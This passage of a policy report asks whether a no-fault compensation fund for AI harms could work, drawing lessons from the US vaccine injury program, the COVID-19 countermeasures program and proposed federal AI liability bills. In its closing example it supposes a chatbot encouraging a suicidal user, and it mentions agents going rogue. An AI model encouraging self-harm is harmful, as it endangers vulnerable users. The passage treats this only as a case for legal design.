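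Immunity would help OpenAI but not the reporter. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defense against some lawsuits if they were certified by a private body after an audit. Haykel fears that these bodies would compete for developers' business by being lenient. He is more open to limited protection, such as a cap on damages or a bar on claims by developers' customers but not by bystanders.

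A fund could pay the reporter without determining who was to blame. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for unauthorized transactions by financial agents, but the reporter's $31 loss might fall below its minimum claim. Setting the levy for a broader fund would be hard because nobody has good data on how often agents cause each kind of loss. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid subsidizing the rest.

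Haykel favors exploring combinations of approaches. The federal fund for oil spills pays victims when the company responsible can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund that did the same could pay people quickly and still hold careless developers responsible. The fund would have the difficult task of proving who was responsible, but victims would not have to wait for the result.

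### Losses too large for any fund

All these funds are designed for injuries that occur at a low, fairly steady rate. Vaccine injuries are mostly separate events, whereas millions of copies of one AI model could fail in the same way on the same day. At $250,000 a death, about 18,600 deaths would empty the vaccine program's $4.66 billion fund, even if it paid nothing for medical care. Raising the levy afterward would mean collecting from companies that the disaster might already have bankrupted.

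In 2020, Erdélyi and Erdélyi considered a crisis large enough to drain an AI fund "a highly remote possibility", but acknowledged that this could change. By September 2026, ARI and its allies were warning senators of catastrophic risks, citing a summer of incidents involving multiple AI agents.

Ordinary lawsuits fail here too, because a company can lose no more than it owns and so has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a thousand times worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest the developer was also risking one.

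Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, but the developer could never pay $10 trillion. The same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a modest accident. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer faces an expected cost of $100 million and has a reason to fix the flaw.

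In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could do this well. Such punitive damages might be unconstitutional, a catastrophe might happen without a smaller accident to foreshadow it, and juries would have to guess the probabilities. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

Trout would have the government insure these losses and charge developers in advance. Developers would pay a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size, based on the estimated risk. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting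 its fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers supported. Under the standard formula for this kind of matching, a project would receive $16 million in total if four developers gave $1 million each, but no match if one developer gave $4 million.

This would be a much better signal than a flat tax if the estimates were accurate. But experts have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and Trout accepts that both the survey method and the matching formula need more testing. The government also couldn't compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe. For the worst risks, the program would therefore work only as a tax on danger, and its whole value would be in giving developers a reason to be more careful.

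### What Congress is considering

The leading federal proposals favor liability over a compensation fund. Hashim and colleagues describe three major bills on advanced AI. They consider the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

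Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that even the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

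One bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers from claims over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it. Developers would have to publish details of how their systems work and fail. The professionals would bear the liability, and because the bill creates no fund, a harmed patient or client would have to sue them. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

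Congress could also shield AI companies from lawsuits without explicitly granting them immunity. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Most tort law is state law, so the wording of the override clause could decide whether injured people can still sue. The vaccine Act expressly preserved state law as the general rule, but the Supreme Court held that one of the Act's exceptions ruled out every design claim.

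## Whether the program paid quickly and fairly, and whether an AI fund would

In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reports that special masters met their 240-day deadline for fewer than 5% of vaccine petitions.

Engstrom was writing about a plan to move medical malpractice suits into special "health courts", and she studied the vaccine program because it already used similar procedures. She drew on thousands of pages of transcripts from the commission that advises the program, along with federal audits, surveys, and interviews with people who had worked in the program.

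### Slower than promised

Petitions filed from 1999 to March 2014 took about five and a half years on average, while tort cases that reached a judgment took 25.6 months.

That comparison makes the program look worse than it was for most people. More than half of the petitions from those years blamed vaccines for autism, and special masters put thousands of them on hold while hearing test cases. The tort average also includes many simpler disputes. Malpractice suits that reached a verdict are a closer match, and they took about 33 months. Petitioners caused some of the delay by asking for time to collect medical records and expert reports, but auditors found they needed more evidence partly because the government was contesting more claims.

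When Engstrom wrote, claims filed since 2009 had taken an average of only 1.6 years to resolve. She warned that this left out unfinished cases, which could push the average up. Van Tassel and Hoffman report in *At-Risk Populations & Vaccine Injury Compensation* that the average was 575 days before 2017 and 751 days since. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) now puts the average at two to three years. About 3,400 petitions were pending on August 1, 2026. The program resolved 1,307 in fiscal 2025, so clearing the backlog at that rate would take more than two and a half years, even with no new petitions.

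From 2002 to 2005, people found to qualify for compensation then waited a median of 484 to 564 days for their award, depending on the year. Congress had already capped payments for pain and suffering and set a formula for children's lost wages, so the two sides argued mostly about future care. In one case, they disagreed over a $40 pair of high-top shoes for a severely disabled 14-year-old.

### Different judges, different results

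In a 1999 review of 786 claims, Derry Ridgway found that approval rates ranged from 32.8% to 65.8% among special masters who had decided more than 50 claims. Most petitions are assigned to special masters at random, so the rates should have been roughly the same. Success also varied by lawyer, though some lawyers may have picked stronger cases.

Those figures are old, and Engstrom knew of no evidence on whether juries are more consistent. Special masters also decide fewer cases outright than the figures suggest. Of the 11,050 successful petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, about 5% won through a court decision, while the government conceded 36% and settled 59%. But lawyers settle with earlier decisions in mind, so a special master's reputation can still affect what a petitioner gets.

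Dorit Reiss, also a law professor, disputes Engstrom's verdict that the program "stumbled" in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015). She calls Engstrom's study thorough but argues that the program is imperfect, not a failure. She points out that opponents of vaccination were already using the study to argue for abolishing the program. In her view, ordinary courts would be harder on people with valid claims and would endanger the vaccine supply.

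Engstrom concedes much of this, writing that she can only occasionally show the program doing worse than the tort system on similar claims. She mainly compares the program with what Congress promised, which is the right comparison when supporters of an AI fund promise quick payment. Pearl praises the program's track record without mentioning these delays.

### Injuries with more than one possible cause

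Engstrom gives four reasons for the program's trouble. The first is that causation is hard to prove. A vaccine injury usually leaves no visible mark that sets it apart from an ordinary illness. Many neurological disorders first appear in infancy, when children get most of their shots, so some will follow a vaccination by coincidence.

Workers' compensation has the same difficulty with diseases. Engstrom cites figures from 1980 showing that 9.8% of claims for workplace accidents went to a formal hearing, compared with 62.7% of claims for occupational disease. Neither group of workers had to prove fault, but the cause of a disease was harder to establish than the cause of an accident.

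### Who controls the injury table

The injury table was supposed to avoid these arguments, and at first it did. Before 1995, 74% of petitions claimed a table injury. The health secretary revised the table in 1995 and 1997, relying largely on reviews by the Institute of Medicine. She added more injuries than she removed, but she removed the ones that petitioners claimed most often. The share of petitions claiming a table injury fell to 55% by 1999 and about 2% by 2014.

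People with off-table claims waited longer than those with table injuries, who as of 1999 were nearly three times as likely to receive compensation. Parents sued over the revisions, and the chief special master accused the government of changing the rules in its own favor.

The secretary had a reasonable defense, since a table that ignores new research will lead the program to pay for injuries that vaccines do not cause. But research often cannot show whether a vaccine causes an injury. In 1994 the Institute of Medicine could neither confirm nor rule out a link for two-thirds of the 75 conditions it reviewed. Someone still had to decide whether to compensate petitioners when the evidence was inconclusive, and science alone could not settle that.

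In 2017 the department added shoulder injuries from badly placed shots to the table, which made such claims easier to prove. Van Tassel and Hoffman repeat the department's statement that this "dramatically" increased claims. But most of the increase seems to have come earlier, since HRSA's yearly counts show filings rising from 633 in fiscal 2014 to 1,120 in fiscal 2016. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,713 petitions resolved between June 2024 and November 2025. About 85% ended in compensation, and the health department conceded 592 of them. The department can also concede off-table claims, so these concessions are only indirect evidence that the table matters again.

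In January 2021, the first Trump administration issued a rule removing shoulder injuries from the Vaccine Injury Table, but the Biden administration rescinded it before it took effect. Filings reached 2,057 that fiscal year, probably because people hurried to file before the change.

The health secretary can still add injuries to the table or remove them by regulation (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office and has since replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. In October 2026 he launched a program to study and document health problems that people report after vaccination (Reuters, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). The program includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting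 suspected injuries. None of the measures in the story changes the table, but they could produce reports that a secretary might cite when changing it.

An AI fund with a table would give some official the same power. An official friendly to the industry could remove harms from the table, and a hostile one could make companies pay for harms that AI did not cause.

### What the autism petitions did

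In fiscal 2001, people filed 215 petitions. Two years later they filed 2,592, mostly because parents had come to believe that vaccines caused autism. Research has found no such link. By 2011 the program had received more than 5,600 autism petitions. Special masters rejected the test cases, and the program then dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal 2011 and 2012.

A general court can absorb a surge in one kind of case because other kinds may be falling, but the vaccine program's few special masters hear only vaccine cases. The program had already fallen behind once, when officials expected about 1,000 claims for vaccinations given before October 1988 and received about 4,500.

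The autism cases also led to years of disputes over whether an injury belonged in the program or in court. Many parents blamed thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. The 1986 Act does not cover harm from an "adulterant or contaminant" added to a vaccine, so parents who wanted to sue argued that thimerosal was one. Manufacturers and the health department answered that it was an ingredient. Congress passed a law siding with the manufacturers in 2002 and repealed it the next year. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that families could sue companies that made thimerosal because those companies were not vaccine manufacturers.

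The Act covers only claims by people who received a vaccine, so other parents sued over their own loss of a healthy child's companionship. Engstrom counts at least 350 lawsuits and 11 proposed class actions, all of which the Act left room for despite careful drafting in 1986.

### Fighting without a defendant

Special masters complained in the 1990s that government lawyers were "over-litigating" vaccine claims, and members of Congress made similar complaints. These cases should be fairly friendly, since the manufacturer is not a party and the petitioner's lawyer usually gets paid whether the claim succeeds or fails.

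Some of the program's founders expected families to manage without lawyers. About a fifth of those who had filed by August 1991 tried, and a federal inspector reported that special masters had dismissed all of their cases for lack of evidence. Engstrom found that workers' compensation, no-fault car insurance and state funds for birth injuries also came to rely more on lawyers and hearings. She suspects that any scheme that replaces lawsuits will come to resemble them if it lasts long enough. The vaccine program's high rate of concessions and settlements since then suggests that this trend can at least partly reverse.

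### What people receive

According to the Reuters story, the program has awarded about $5 billion on some 12,300 claims since 1988, or roughly $400,000 each. HRSA's more complete count is $5.02 billion in 13,283 awards, or about $378,000 each. Recent awards are much smaller, averaging about $138,000 in fiscal 2025, compared with $402,000 in fiscal 2015.

That fall may reflect a change in the kinds of claims filed rather than less generous awards. Adults now bring about 94% of petitions, mostly over flu shots, and an injured shoulder costs far less than lifelong care for a child with brain damage. The $250,000 limit for pain and suffering, which HRSA (2025) still lists, is stronger evidence of inadequate payment. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so the limit would need to be about $750,000 to have the same value today. The death benefit has lost value in the same way.

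Congress justified these limits by promising quick decisions. The House report on the Act warned that without quick and certain decisions, "the compensation system would work an injustice upon the petitioner". Petitioners still face the limits, but decisions have mostly not been quick.

Lawyers' fees and costs also rose from about 9% of what the program paid out on claims in fiscal 2015 to 31% in fiscal 2025, partly because awards shrank. Victims still get a larger share than in tort cases, but supporters of an AI fund should not count on the 85% that Ball cites.

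### A no-fault program that rejects almost everyone

People hurt by COVID-19 vaccines have to use the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers vaccines, drugs and equipment for public health emergencies. The health department, not a special master, decides each claim, and nobody can appeal the decision to a court.

Claimants must file within a year of the vaccination, even if symptoms appear later, and the program covers only serious injuries. They need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the vaccine caused the injury, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". The program pays nothing for lawyers or for pain and suffering, and at most $50,000 for each year of lost income.

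By June 1, 2026, the department had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible (fewer than 2%), and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Another 6,756 claims were undecided. Some of the rejected claims were surely weak or incomplete, so the rate alone does not show how many deserving people the department turned away. But the two programs show that the term "no-fault" guarantees little. If Congress shielded AI companies from lawsuits and left the details of a fund for later, injured people could end up with a fund like the COVID-19 program.

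### Three AI injuries

Applying Engstrom's findings to AI requires inference. She thinks no-fault schemes work best for visible, traumatic accidents such as crashes and shootings, and worst for harms like those from drugs or cigarettes. The schemes don't always succeed even for crashes, since several states repealed their no-fault car insurance laws after costs rose.

**A driverless car hits a pedestrian.** This is the easiest of the three cases. A table could list fractures, head injuries and other wounds that a doctor records within three days of a collision with a car that was driving itself. The car's data would normally show when it hit someone and whether a person had taken control. Back pain that begins a month later would be harder to link to the collision.

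Boundary disputes would arise over the roles of everyone else involved. Suppose a passenger grabbed the wheel a second before the impact. The manufacturer might say that a human was driving, which would send the case to court. The pedestrian might want to sue the company that made a faulty sensor, arguing, as the thimerosal families did, that a supplier is not a manufacturer. Or a surgeon might botch the operation on her leg. In most states, whoever caused a crash is also liable for some of the harm from bad treatment afterward. If the fund handled the crash and a court handled the surgeon's mistake, the two would have to divide the harm to her leg between them.

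**A diagnostic system misses a tumor.** As with a missed melanoma, a table would need more than a condition and a time window. It could list cancers that doctors find at a later stage within, say, 18 months of a scan the software marked as clear. The fund would need experts to re-examine the old scan to exclude tumors that were invisible on it or already incurable, and experts often disagree. In one study Engstrom cites, doctors who reviewed malpractice files disagreed with each other in 34.3% of cases.

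Payment would be difficult even if they agreed. More than 20 states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival. If a woman's chance fell from 60% to 35% while the tumor went unnoticed, the fund would have to decide how much to pay for those 25 percentage points. It would also have to decide whether it covered the case, because a radiologist may have looked at the scan too. The hospital would have a reason to blame the software and send her to the fund. If she had strong evidence against the radiologist, she might prefer a malpractice suit with no $250,000 cap.

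A simple table entry might cover any suicide within a week of using a chatbot. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 30% of them had used a chatbot in their last week, about 14,700 deaths would fit the entry even if chatbots had caused none of them. At $250,000 each, the fund would owe nearly $3.7 billion a year. Childhood vaccines and neurological disorders raised the same problem, but people use chatbots far more often than they get vaccines.

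A narrower entry could require a chat log in which the person spoke of wanting to die and the chatbot encouraged it. The log would be much better evidence, but requiring it would make payment depend on how badly the chatbot behaved, which is close to asking whether the company was at fault. The log also wouldn't show that the person would otherwise have lived. Vaccine petitioners can get their own medical records, but a family may not have the chat log. The company may hold it, so the fund would need the power to demand it.

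Parents might still sue over their own loss, as some did in the autism cases. If the chatbot ran on another company's model, the two companies could disagree about which of them the fund protected. Families with the most damaging chat logs would have the most reason to want a jury. In Florida's fund for birth injuries, parents with strong negligence claims found ways to avoid the fund and sue. If the same happened with an AI fund, it would keep the doubtful cases and companies would still face the worst ones in court, unless Congress took away the families' right to sue.
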